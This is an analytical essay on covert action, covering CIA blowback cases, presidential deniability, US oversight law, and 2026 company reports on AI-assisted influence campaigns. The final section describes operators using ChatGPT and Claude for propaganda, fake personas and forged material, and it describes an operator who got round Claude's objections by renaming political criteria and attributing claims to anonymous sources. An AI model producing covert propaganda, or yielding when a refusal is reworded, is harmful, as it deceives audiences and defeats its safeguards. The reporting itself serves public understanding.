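The Congo shows how hard it is to attribute later violence to a covert operation. In September 1960 the army chief Joseph Mobutu, later known as Mobutu Sese Seko, seized power from Patrice Lumumba with money and encouragement from the CIA, which thus helped to decide who would rule the country for the next three decades. Denison notes that the Congo's crisis lasted another five years, with civil wars that killed an estimated 100,000 people. But the CIA did not start the crisis, because the army had already mutinied and the province of Katanga had declared independence in July.

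O'Rourke's matching, like Levin's comparison of similar elections, can account only for conditions that someone has measured. She accepts that countless factors influence a decision to intervene, many of them specific to one country, and treats her statistics as one piece of evidence alongside her case studies.

Failed attempts also tended to have different targets from successful ones. American operations replaced the government in about 10 per cent of attempts against Soviet allies and about 70 per cent of attempts against American allies. Most failures therefore involved governments that were already hostile and likely to clash with the United States. O'Rourke's matching took account of alliances and past disputes, so hostility probably does not explain the whole increase. Failure itself could plausibly make things worse, because it leaves an angry government in power with proof of what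 the sponsor tried to do.

It is also hard to separate the effect of failure on civil war from the effect of handing out weapons in these data. Of the 39 failed attempts, 31 involved arming dissidents, which is a way of starting or prolonging a civil war, so in those countries the war may have been the operation itself. Alexander Downes makes a similar point about open and covert interventions together in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. More than 40 per cent of the countries concerned had a civil war within ten years, and some of those wars were part of removing the old government.

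In Latin America, there is better evidence against the idea that the CIA simply chose countries in decline. Absher and colleagues (2024) report that its targets were, if anything, richer and more democratic than other countries in the region that had coups in the same decades, with more civil liberties and a stronger rule of law. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a country with more democracy has more to lose in any coup, whoever sponsors it, and five cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

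The link between failed attempts and later hostility is the best supported of these findings because it is large, remains after matching similar cases, and has an obvious explanation. The claim that covert action caused civil wars is less certain, except where the sponsor supplied the rebels.

### What sponsors gained

Some sponsors did benefit. *Commercial Imperialism* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) found that after CIA interventions in the Cold War, the target countries bought far more from the United States, while their exports to it did not change. The increase was concentrated in industries where American producers had a comparative disadvantage, meaning that other countries could supply the goods relatively more cheaply. This suggests political influence, because new governments that had simply become more open to trade should have bought more of what America was good at making.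 A 2010 version of the study by Berger and colleagues found that foreign governments had bought the extra products directly, which supports this reading.

O'Rourke, however, found that covert attempts had no significant effect on trade with the United States. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Berger and colleagues included operations that kept friendly governments in power, which O'Rourke left out, and a ruler who depends on the CIA for survival has a strong reason to buy American goods. Ćorić (2016), in *CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War*, repeated the analysis by Berger and colleagues with different data and confirmed most of the findings, but concluded that changes in tariffs could also explain the rise in imports. American firms probably did sell more, but how the interventions increased their sales is still disputed.

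A sponsor may also not care about good relations with the target. In the published exchange *Reconsidering the Outcomes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* (Su, Downes and O'Rourke, 2018), Ruolin Su objects that later conflict does not prove an operation failed if its purpose was to weaken a rival. The United States armed Afghan rebels in the 1980s mainly to hurt the Soviet Union, whose army became stuck in a long and costly war. In the debate among Rovner and colleagues, Jenna Jordan similarly argues that counting later wars does not show whether the sponsor got the policies it wanted.

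Afghanistan is also the most disputed example of blowback. Johnson wrote his article a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many people have since argued that the CIA created al-Qaeda, the group responsible. The American commission that investigated the attacks found that Osama bin Laden and his associates had their own sources of money and training and received little or no American help. A more defensible claim is that the war, which American money helped to prolong, gave foreign militants a place to meet and fight. Even so, al-Qaeda's leaders and the governments that sheltered them made their own decisions in the following decade.

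### Vaccination in Pakistan and the Philippines

Some operations damage institutions that people of all political views need to be able to trust. In 2011 the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the hope of getting DNA from children in the compound. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, cited the story as evidence that vaccinators were spies.

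Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann measured the effect in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They compared children whose vaccinations were due before the news broke with children whose vaccinations were due afterwards. They then checked whether the difference between these groups was larger in districts where more people voted for Islamist parties, and so were more likely to believe the Taliban. This comparison excludes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage.

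Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties in a district. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a district and the average, so the fall was substantial. The method compares districts, so it does not give the total fall across Pakistan. It also cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban propaganda that exploited it. But the propaganda was effective partly because its central claim, that a vaccination drive had been a cover for spies, was true.

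In 2012 militant commanders banned polio vaccination in parts of north-western Pakistan, citing both spying and American drone strikes, and gunmen began killing vaccinators. Attacks on aid workers in the region had started before 2011, so the CIA's use of a vaccination programme as cover was not their only cause. In 2014 the White House told the heads of American schools of public health that the CIA had stopped this practice.

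In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had secretly used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese medical aid in the Philippines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its reporters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that posed as Filipinos. The campaign ran from 2020 into 2021. The posts attacked Chinese masks and test kits, and later the Sinovac vaccine, the first Covid vaccine available in the country. A related effort in Central Asia and the Middle East suggested to Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine.

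By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated. The posts can't be blamed for most of this, because supplies were short and many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since 2017, when the maker of a new dengue vaccine announced that it could make a later infection more severe in some people who had never had dengue. Reuters did not measure how many people refused a vaccine because of the posts. The evidence of harm is therefore much weaker than in Pakistan, although the intention to create distrust was much clearer.

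Exposure also had a different effect in each country. The Abbottabad drive did most of its harm after the public learned of it, and might have done little if it had stayed secret. The posts in the Philippines could discourage vaccination only while readers believed fellow citizens had written them. Their exposure three years later gave people a reason to distrust whatever the United States said about health in the next epidemic.

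Foreign aid has suffered too. Denison reports that Russia, China, Egypt, Venezuela and Hungary, among others, have restricted or expelled democracy, humanitarian and civil society programmes because they suspected the programmes of organising a change of government. Autocrats have good reason to exaggerate this threat, but real operations make the accusation easier to believe, and it does the most harm to local activists who have never dealt with an intelligence service.

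### Propaganda that came home

A planted story can also deceive the sponsor's own public. The Church Committee examined this problem, which CIA officers called "fallout" or "replay", in its 1976 final report. A newspaper abroad prints a false or slanted article that the CIA supplied, foreign correspondents notice it, and an American newspaper repeats it to readers who do not know their own government wrote it.

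The committee found that the CIA had owned two news services in Europe, and that more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. The agency had also produced, subsidised or sponsored over 1,000 books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. One was *The Penkovskiy Papers*, which sold widely in the United States in 1965 as the journal of a Soviet officer who had spied for the West. According to the committee, people working for the CIA had prepared it from real case files, and the publisher did not know the agency was involved.

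In 1970, while the CIA was trying to keep Salvador Allende from taking office in Chile, its officers listed the places where newspapers had picked up their material. They reported items in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, along with pickup in several Latin American capitals, as part of the campaign's good coverage.

CIA officials knew that stories they planted abroad would reach Americans. A 1967 internal instruction called fallout in the United States from foreign publications "inevitable and consequently permissible". The Church Committee objected that citizens and their representatives were judging foreign policy partly on material that the government had secretly written to influence people in other countries. It did not find that the agency had usually aimed these stories at Americans, and it did not measure how many readers they had misled.

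Current US law bans covert action only when it is intended to influence Americans, so the ban does not clearly cover a story planted abroad that reaches American readers by accident.

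## Did sponsors control what was done in their name?

American presidents usually chose the aims of covert action, but often did not choose the methods and sometimes did not know them. One cause was plausible deniability, because an arrangement that lets a president honestly deny an operation also keeps him from supervising it. Another was that the CIA worked through rebels, exiles and criminals with their own aims. Congress has since required presidents to approve covert action in writing, with mixed results.

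### Orders given by hint

The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) contains the most detailed evidence of who authorised what. It covers Fidel Castro in Cuba, Patrice Lumumba in the Congo, Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile. American officials plotted to kill Castro and Lumumba. Local conspirators whom the United States had encouraged killed the other three men.

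The plots against Castro ran from 1960 to 1965, under three presidents, and nobody has established that any of the three approved them. The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* describes how this could happen.

Members of the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations demanded that the CIA "get rid of" Castro but did not say how. John McCone, who became director of the CIA in 1961, later wrote that such phrases meant replacing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, his head of covert operations, took them as permission to kill Castro. Helms's assistant felt the same pressure but testified that it had never occurred to him to take it as permission to kill.

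Subordinates reported back in equally vague terms. Richard Bissell, Helms's predecessor, and a colleague told the previous director, Allen Dulles, about a plan to have American gangsters kill Castro. By their own account, they told him "circumlocutiously", and only after the CIA had contacted the gangsters and offered a price. Bissell assumed that Dulles would tell the president in the same roundabout way, but Helms testified that plausible deniability ruled out going to the president. Two successive heads of covert operations therefore disagreed about whether the president was supposed to know.

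Senior officials who learned part of what the CIA was doing did not ask for more. In early 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, learned that the CIA was developing a general capability for assassination and raised no objection. In May 1962 CIA officers told Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, about an earlier attempt to kill Castro. They did not tell him that the plot was still running. They recalled that he was annoyed because no one had consulted him.

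Approval also continued to count after the person who gave it had left. Helms and William Harvey, the officer in charge of the plot, carried on without telling McCone when he replaced Dulles, partly because they believed Dulles had already approved it. Harvey testified that in April 1962 the plot was not advanced enough to mention. By August he had decided to end it, so he thought it was too late to tell McCone.

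The Church Committee could not determine who had authorised the CIA's assassination plots. It found the chain of command "so ambiguous that it is difficult to be certain at what levels" officials had known of and approved them. Perhaps no president authorised them, or perhaps one did so in private and plausible deniability worked as intended. The surviving evidence fits both explanations, and much of it is testimony from people with something to protect. CIA officers could excuse themselves by saying they thought they had permission, and White House officials could do so by saying they never knew.

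The evidence against a president is strongest in Lumumba's case. A National Security Council staff member testified that, at a meeting on 18 August 1960, he heard Eisenhower say something he took as an order to kill Lumumba. Others at the meeting remembered no such order. Eight days after the meeting, Dulles cabled the CIA's office in the Congo that Lumumba's removal was "an urgent and prime objective", and within weeks the CIA had sent poison. The committee thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but it did not make this a formal finding because too much testimony contradicted it.

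Vague orders did not always lead to a murder plot. Helms, by then director of the CIA, said that President Nixon's pressure in 1970 to keep Salvador Allende from power in Chile was as intense as the earlier pressure over Castro. This time he did not treat it as permission to kill, because he had already decided that the CIA would not assassinate anyone while he was director. No president had yet forbidden assassination, so the restraint came from Helms. He also issued the first written ban, an internal CIA order, in 1972.

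### Hiding the sponsor at the Bay of Pigs

Deniability can also spoil an operation that a president has approved. In March 1960 Eisenhower authorised the CIA to train Cuban exiles who would slip into Cuba and organise guerrillas, at an estimated cost of $4.4 million. By April 1961 the operation had grown into an invasion by about 1,500 men and had cost more than $46 million, but officials were still trying to hide the American role.

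*Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961) describes how this affected the plan. Kirkpatrick was the CIA's inspector general, and he and his staff interviewed about 125 CIA employees.

The planners first chose a landing site near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray Mountains, where a beaten force might have survived as guerrillas. Kennedy rejected the plan in March 1961 for political reasons. The landing now had to look like guerrillas arriving to support a Cuban revolt, so the exiles had to come ashore quietly at night and capture an airfield from which their planes could operate. Unlike Trinidad, the Zapata Peninsula, on the Bay of Pigs, had a suitable airfield. But its strip of coast backed by swamp was poor country for guerrillas, and the CIA made no proper plan to rescue the force if the landing failed.

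The exiles flew old B-26 bombers. A privately funded group could plausibly have owned them, and they could pass for planes defecting from Castro's air force, but they were no match for his jets. Washington also refused to let the exiles fly from American bases, and kept American crews out of combat until the second day. On 15 April eight bombers attacked three Cuban airfields, and one pilot then landed in Florida and announced that defectors had carried out the raid. The CIA estimated that it had destroyed half of Castro's air force.

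A second strike, at dawn on 17 April, was supposed to destroy the rest of Castro's planes. Kennedy cancelled it the evening before, when the landing force was already committed. The remaining planes sank a supply ship and drove the others away, and within three days the invaders had run out of ammunition and lost.

Kennedy had cancelled the strike through his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, who was to tell him of any overriding reason to keep it. Rusk offered to let Bissell and the CIA's deputy director telephone the president. They declined, and Rusk concluded that they did not think the strike vital. Yet earlier that evening the head of the project had warned Bissell that cancelling it would be disastrous. The CIA had also never given Kennedy a detailed written plan explaining why the strike mattered. Kennedy's order was clear and his subordinates obeyed it, but he gave it without the information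 he needed.

Some of the other precautions were absurd. The CIA did without a certain surgical tent because someone might have traced it to the United States. Its propaganda station, Radio Swan, advertised for public donations, possibly to strengthen its cover as a private business. It received $330 in the next few weeks, against a budget of $900,000. Newspapers had already reported the exiles' training, and Kirkpatrick called plausible denial by this stage "a pathetic illusion".

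Bissell, who had directed the project, wrote the reply. According to the CIA, Kennedy had accepted his resignation before the inspector general finished the survey. Bissell's *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation* argues that the invasion failed because it lost control of the air, which it blames on decisions made by the government as a whole. The CIA had usually argued for whatever would work, while the State Department argued for whatever would hide the American role, and their many separate compromises weakened the operation. Bissell says that officials could read in the newspapers how thin the cover had become, but nobody was ready to admit to an attack on Cuba, and even an inadequate "fig leaf" seemed better than none. He concedes that the limits on air strikes brought little political advantage.

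Kirkpatrick warns against blaming the invasion's failure entirely on the cancelled strike. The 1,500 invaders faced an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000, and no organised resistance in Cuba was ready to join them. He thinks the CIA should have told Kennedy that the odds had become poor and advised him to call off the invasion.

Bissell was defending his own record. Kirkpatrick judged no one outside the CIA, so his survey cannot show how much of the blame belonged to the president or the State Department. Both men agree that trying to hide the American role made the military plan worse. They disagree about whether the invasion could otherwise have succeeded, and the numbers better support Kirkpatrick's view.

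### Proxies with aims of their own

The intermediaries who keep a sponsor hidden can refuse when the sponsor tells them to stop. After the Bay of Pigs, the CIA told the Dominican conspirators to "turn off" their plan to kill Trujillo, because the US government was not ready to deal with the aftermath. They replied that the assassination was their own affair. Americans had already given them three pistols and three carbines. The US government then refused to give them machine guns, but they killed Trujillo anyway at the end of May 1961.

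In October 1963 the American ambassador in South Vietnam, Henry Cabot Lodge, reported that he could not halt the generals' coup against Diem. Officials in Washington rejected the idea that they had no power even to delay it. The coup took place within three days. In both countries the United States could offer or withhold help, but the conspirators no longer needed much of it.

The Cuban exiles were harder to manage because there were more of them. The CIA had assembled several factions into a front organisation, and each faction wanted supplies to go only to its own followers in Cuba. The front's coordinator made unauthorised broadcasts from his own boat until American authorities stopped him. The leaders agreed on a chairman only after the CIA threatened to stop supporting them. According to Bissell's reply, the CIA feared political quarrels and leaks, so it kept the leaders away from the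 troops and did not tell them the invasion was imminent.

By the spring of 1961 the exile soldiers had become a reason to go ahead with the invasion. They were growing restless in their camp in Guatemala, whose government wanted them gone. If Kennedy had sent them home, they would have told people what they had been training for. Kirkpatrick thought this embarrassment would have been much less damaging than the defeat, but the prospect of it made the invasion harder to cancel with every month of training.

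Criminals were hard for their sponsors to control. In the Congo, a senior CIA officer recommended an agent, code-named WI/ROGUE, because he would carry out any assignment "without pangs of conscience". This made him useful but also hard to predict. In December 1960 he asked another CIA agent to join an "execution squad". The American gangsters in the Castro plot later used their CIA connection to avoid prosecution, which gave them a hold over the government.

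The killing of Schneider shows that a sponsor can remain exposed to a proxy's crime after withdrawing its support. Schneider, the head of the Chilean army, opposed a coup, and a group of conspirators fatally wounded him in October 1970 while trying to kidnap him. The Church Committee concluded that the CIA had withdrawn active support from this group before the attempt. But the National Security Archive (2025) reports that the CIA withheld records from the committee showing $35,000 in "hush money" for the killers, to help them flee and to conceal the agency's role. The committee therefore judged the case on an incomplete record. The payment shows that the CIA still had something to fear from people it no longer controlled, though it does not prove that the CIA wanted Schneider dead.

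### Shielding Reagan in the Iran-Contra affair

In the plots against Castro, subordinates guessed what a president wanted. In the Iran-Contra affair, a senior official said he had deliberately kept the president from knowing.

In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from helping the Contras in Nicaragua. The National Security Council staff took over the work, using the private supply network that the capture of Eugene Hasenfus later exposed. Separately, President Reagan approved secret sales of missiles to Iran, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Oliver North, who ran the network, used some of the profits from those sales to fund the Contras.

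North's superior, the national security adviser John Poindexter, testified to Congress in July 1987 that he had approved the diversion of money and had deliberately not told Reagan, so that the president could deny knowing about it if it came out. He said he was sure Reagan would have approved. Reagan denied this. North testified that he had written memoranda asking for the president's approval and had assumed that he had it. Like Bissell with Dulles a quarter of a century earlier, North believed that his superior had consulted the president.

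Deniability did not protect Reagan very well. After the Iran-Contra story broke in November 1986, his approval rating in one national poll fell from 67 to 46 per cent in a month. He could say he had not known about the diversion, but this made him look unaware of what his own staff were doing.

The conclusion that Reagan did not know money from the missile sales was diverted to the Contras rests heavily on Poindexter's word. In December 1985 Reagan signed a finding that approved, after the fact, the CIA's help with a missile shipment the previous month. Poindexter testified that he later tore it up because it would have embarrassed the president. North shredded other papers. An independent prosecutor found no credible evidence that Reagan knew of the diversion, but he could not examine the destroyed documents. Reagan certainly knew about the missile sales. He had also told his staff to keep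 the Contras going, and they chose a method that Congress had tried to prohibit.

### Was the CIA a "rogue elephant"?

Senator Frank Church suggested during his committee's inquiry that the CIA might have behaved like "a rogue elephant on a rampage". Peter Wyden charged in his 1979 book on the Bay of Pigs that the agency had acted "out of control and independently", according to Pfeiffer's internal CIA history. A parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike, however, found the CIA "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser.

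The evidence supports Pike on the aims of covert action. Church's own committee had "no doubt" that the highest levels of government had authorised the CIA's general efforts against the leaders it studied. Bissell says the Special Group, the committee of senior officials that approved covert operations, discussed Cuba at 37 meetings in the ten months before Kennedy took office. Kennedy then held seven meetings on the project before the invasion. In Chile, Nixon himself ordered the CIA not to tell the committee that was supposed to approve such operations.

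The evidence on methods is less favourable to the CIA. After the Bay of Pigs, an enlarged Special Group insisted on approving operations in Cuba in what one account called "nauseating detail". When it asked Harvey to report on his activities in Miami in April 1962, he left out the plot to kill Castro. In the Dominican Republic, the CIA asked the State Department's representative not to tell Washington that the conspirators were getting carbines, and neither the department nor the White House knew for several weeks. In Chile, middle-ranking CIA officers sent machine guns to military plotters without consulting even the officer in charge of the programme.

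The rogue agency is therefore mostly a myth, if the phrase means an agency with its own foreign policy. Presidents could use the myth to avoid blame when an operation went wrong, and the officers who ran the plots could avoid it by claiming that the CIA only followed orders. Presidents demanded results, discouraged discussion of the means, and appointed people who would find a way. They chose to give up some of their control, and the Church Committee held them responsible whether or not they had known, because it was their duty to find out.

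### The rules that followed

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on 30 December 1974, was the first law to require a president to tell Congress about covert operations. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation until the president had issued a finding that the operation was important to national security. Because the president had to approve each operation personally, he could no longer claim that he had not been consulted. The Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977 set up permanent intelligence committees to receive the reports.

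The amendment did not require the finding to be in writing, or require the president to tell Congress before an operation began. In 1980 President Carter did not tell Congress in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Congress tightened the rules that year, and later made an informal agreement with William Casey, Reagan's director of the CIA. A 1986 addition promised prior notice of some new shipments of military equipment. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the two sides reportedly agreed to this several months after Reagan had signed a finding for secret missile transfers to Iran, which Congress still did not know about.

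The law that Congress passed in 1991 is still the basis of the present rules. Several of its requirements in the U.S. Code match particular failures in the Iran-Contra affair:

- The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
- A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, as Reagan's did in December 1985.
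- It must name every government agency that will take a significant part, and state whether outsiders will help to pay for the operation or carry it out.
- It cannot authorise anything that breaks American law.
- The president must normally report it in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation starts, and must also report any significant change.

US law bans covert action meant to influence American politics. Since 2014, it has also required a written plan for what the government will do if someone exposes an operation.

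### Where the rules leak

A president can limit who hears about an operation. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can report it to eight leading members of Congress instead of the full committees. He must give reasons, and after 180 days he must either inform the other committee members or explain again why not. He can also delay telling anyone in Congress, but must eventually do so "in a timely fashion", for which the law sets no number of days. Even members who are told cannot veto the operation, and they cannot object in public without revealing a secret.

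A finding must state whether outsiders will take part, but it does not have to name them or explain how anyone will control them. The law sets no equivalent duty for AI systems.

A larger gap is the exception for "traditional military activities". These are operations under a military commander, in a current or expected conflict in which the United States openly acknowledges its overall role. They need no finding, even if they are secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Defense Department generally reports them to the armed services committees rather than the intelligence committees, and often only after they have begun. Two operations with the same purpose and risk of exposure can therefore fall under different rules, depending on whether the CIA or the military runs them.

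The U.S. military ran the fake accounts that attacked Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. In 2019, the year before that campaign began, Congress confirmed that the armed forces could conduct secret operations to influence opinion abroad, even away from active fighting. Such a campaign could go ahead without a president's signature, even though it hid its sponsor and targeted a foreign audience as a classic covert action does.

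The exception for traditional diplomacy can be just as hard to apply. In 1994 Croatia's president asked American diplomats whether the United States would object if Iranian weapons passed through his country to Bosnia, which was under an arms embargo. At Washington's direction, they answered that they had "no instructions". He took this as consent, and the weapons went through. Congress learned of it from the press two years later, and its members disagreed about whether the reply had been ordinary diplomacy or an unreported covert action.

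The rules have worked best at establishing who approved an operation. A signed finding makes it very difficult for a president to deny having known about the operation. Nothing quite like the Iran-Contra affair has come to light since 1991, but that is only moderate evidence of success, because an operation that evaded the law would also be missing from the public record.

Presidential authorisation and congressional oversight have not always established who approved each step of a covert programme. On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a document authorising the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists, but it did not mention how the CIA could interrogate them. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2014 that, according to CIA records, no CIA officer had briefed Bush on the specific methods, which included waterboarding, until April 2006. Bush wrote in his memoirs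 that he had approved them years earlier. Investigators could not reconcile the accounts of what he had known.

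## What have AI-assisted influence campaigns achieved so far?

Most known AI-assisted influence campaigns reached few real people. The more successful ones placed their material in established news outlets or on the radio, and one of them employed researchers who did not know they were working for Russians. None is known to have changed an election result.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what customers ask their models to do. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported "no significant audience increase" due to its services across its first cases. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and by then worked for OpenAI, said that AI helped operators write more and translate better. According to KQED, he thought it did not solve their main problem, which was getting the material to people in a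 way that seemed credible.

### Fake commenters on American technology policy

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company had banned, both probably run from China. The operators of the first, which OpenAI named the "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private technology company whose clients were Chinese provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments in which imaginary Americans complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about electricity prices. Fake accounts posted the results on X with links to real news stories.

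The operators of the second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used terms common in China's police system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. They ordered cartoons attacking American tariffs and specified that they should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. Other fake accounts, probably part of the same network, falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. ChatGPT does not seem to have written those posts.

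Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the scale. OpenAI had a stake because it needs data centres and was itself a target, but it would have been unlikely to choose the lowest rating if it were trying to exaggerate the threat. The operators joined an argument Americans were already having about electricity prices, and there is no sign that they changed it.

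They also used ChatGPT to polish internal reports on how to make Facebook personas look trustworthy, and they asked it for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

### A think tank with copied research

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a more elaborate campaign, run by people very probably in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how they promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-styled "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published a "sovereignty index" whose country rankings favoured Russia.

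OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. The site attributed one article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known the site was using her name, and found that others had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank.

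The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising these articles and to reply to real users of the newsletter site Substack. They did not use it to write any of the articles themselves. They also had it make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

The posts typically got few views, while the Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not tell whether these people knew about the operators or how they were connected to them.

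### A research centre with real researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two campaigns that achieved more. The operators of one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, worked from Russia and targeted countries across Latin America. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

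Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Using the invented name Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded that the staff had worked "in good faith" without knowing that Russians employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

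It is unclear what the operators gained from research about India. They may have wanted a respectable institution to use later, since a real body of work is much harder to dismiss than 34 copied articles.

Their biggest success, which did not involve the centre, was a hoax on schools in Peru. In May 2026, by their own account, they emailed the schools from a fake address for Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools reportedly complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian newspaper reported on one such event, and the story then appeared in Poland. A far-right member of the European Parliament there responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be banned from entering, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians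 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, its first case at that level, because a politician had responded. The rating rests on one reaction, from someone who may have needed little persuading. But if the operators' account is accurate, schools held events they would not otherwise have held, which is stronger evidence of an effect than a count of views.

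Other fakes prompted officials to respond. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, they spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, treats such denials as a sign that a story has become too big to ignore. They may only show that officials deny rumours quickly during a crisis.

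ChatGPT wrote scripts for audio recordings and helped to forge supposedly leaked documents, but NPR reports that fake material was a minority of the work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, much as Cold War officers inflated their results. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the school events existed, but the only evidence for much of the rest is the operators' own account.

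### Invented journalists in real outlets

The other October case, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran. OpenAI thought it looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify the firm or its client. The operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering the articles to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles.

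Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though this does not show how many people read the articles. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles under four of the false names. The American site Daily Kos also carried some, but only in a section where anyone can post without an editor's approval. The articles described as "placed in a real outlet" therefore include some that no editor saw, as well as those an editor chose.

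The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Johnson notes that even the articles often drew few comments or reactions from readers. The campaign was good at getting its articles published, but there is little evidence about whether they persuaded anyone.

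### A radio station in the Central African Republic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose operators used Claude, the company's AI model. One campaign worked through Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

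A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui supplied the topics and talking points, which praised Russia and attacked France. Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts, and the operator told it to remove stylistic habits that might reveal that a machine had written the content. The station broadcast the content every day. The operators also gave away places on a Russian training course for journalists in exchange for airtime for Russian state material on the national broadcaster.

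Claude also did personnel work for the operator. It drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored employees' articles against political criteria, and recommended which employees to keep or dismiss. When Claude objected to the political scoring, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. When asked to name real people as militants to get the security forces to act against them, Claude refused, and the operator then attributed such claims to anonymous sources instead.

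Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because of the daily broadcasts and because local news outlets picked them up. It linked the operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work and that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, reportedly took over in late 2023. Politology may also have been behind Dark Clark, whose operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for stunts that others had already traced to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not establish whether one organisation was behind both operations.

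The researchers in Latin America knew nothing about Russia's role, whereas an employee in Bangui who signed one of these contracts would almost certainly have known about it. Russia's sponsorship was less of a secret in the Central African Republic because Russia had troops there and the government's favour. The deception was aimed at listeners, who were supposed to think the programmes were local.

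Anthropic also found four people using Claude to prepare material for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, whose articles appeared on several Russian and Moldovan outlets in turn so that each seemed to confirm the others. One post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and at least one text aired on Russian television. Anthropic thought the widest genuine reach in all its cases came through state media such as these.

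### Influence sold as a service

Private companies ran several of these campaigns. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran the largest by volume. It used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites, each posing as a local newsroom with its own invented reporters. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them.

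LKM took real journalists' stories and had Claude rewrite them with a political slant chosen for each audience. Sometimes the network published versions of the same story with opposite slants. Anthropic inferred from the changing politics that LKM wrote for whoever was paying. It suspected that one customer had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, because 318 articles dealt with Congo and usually supported its government. But those articles were less than 4 per cent of the total, and Anthropic could not identify any customer or find evidence that a government was directing the work.

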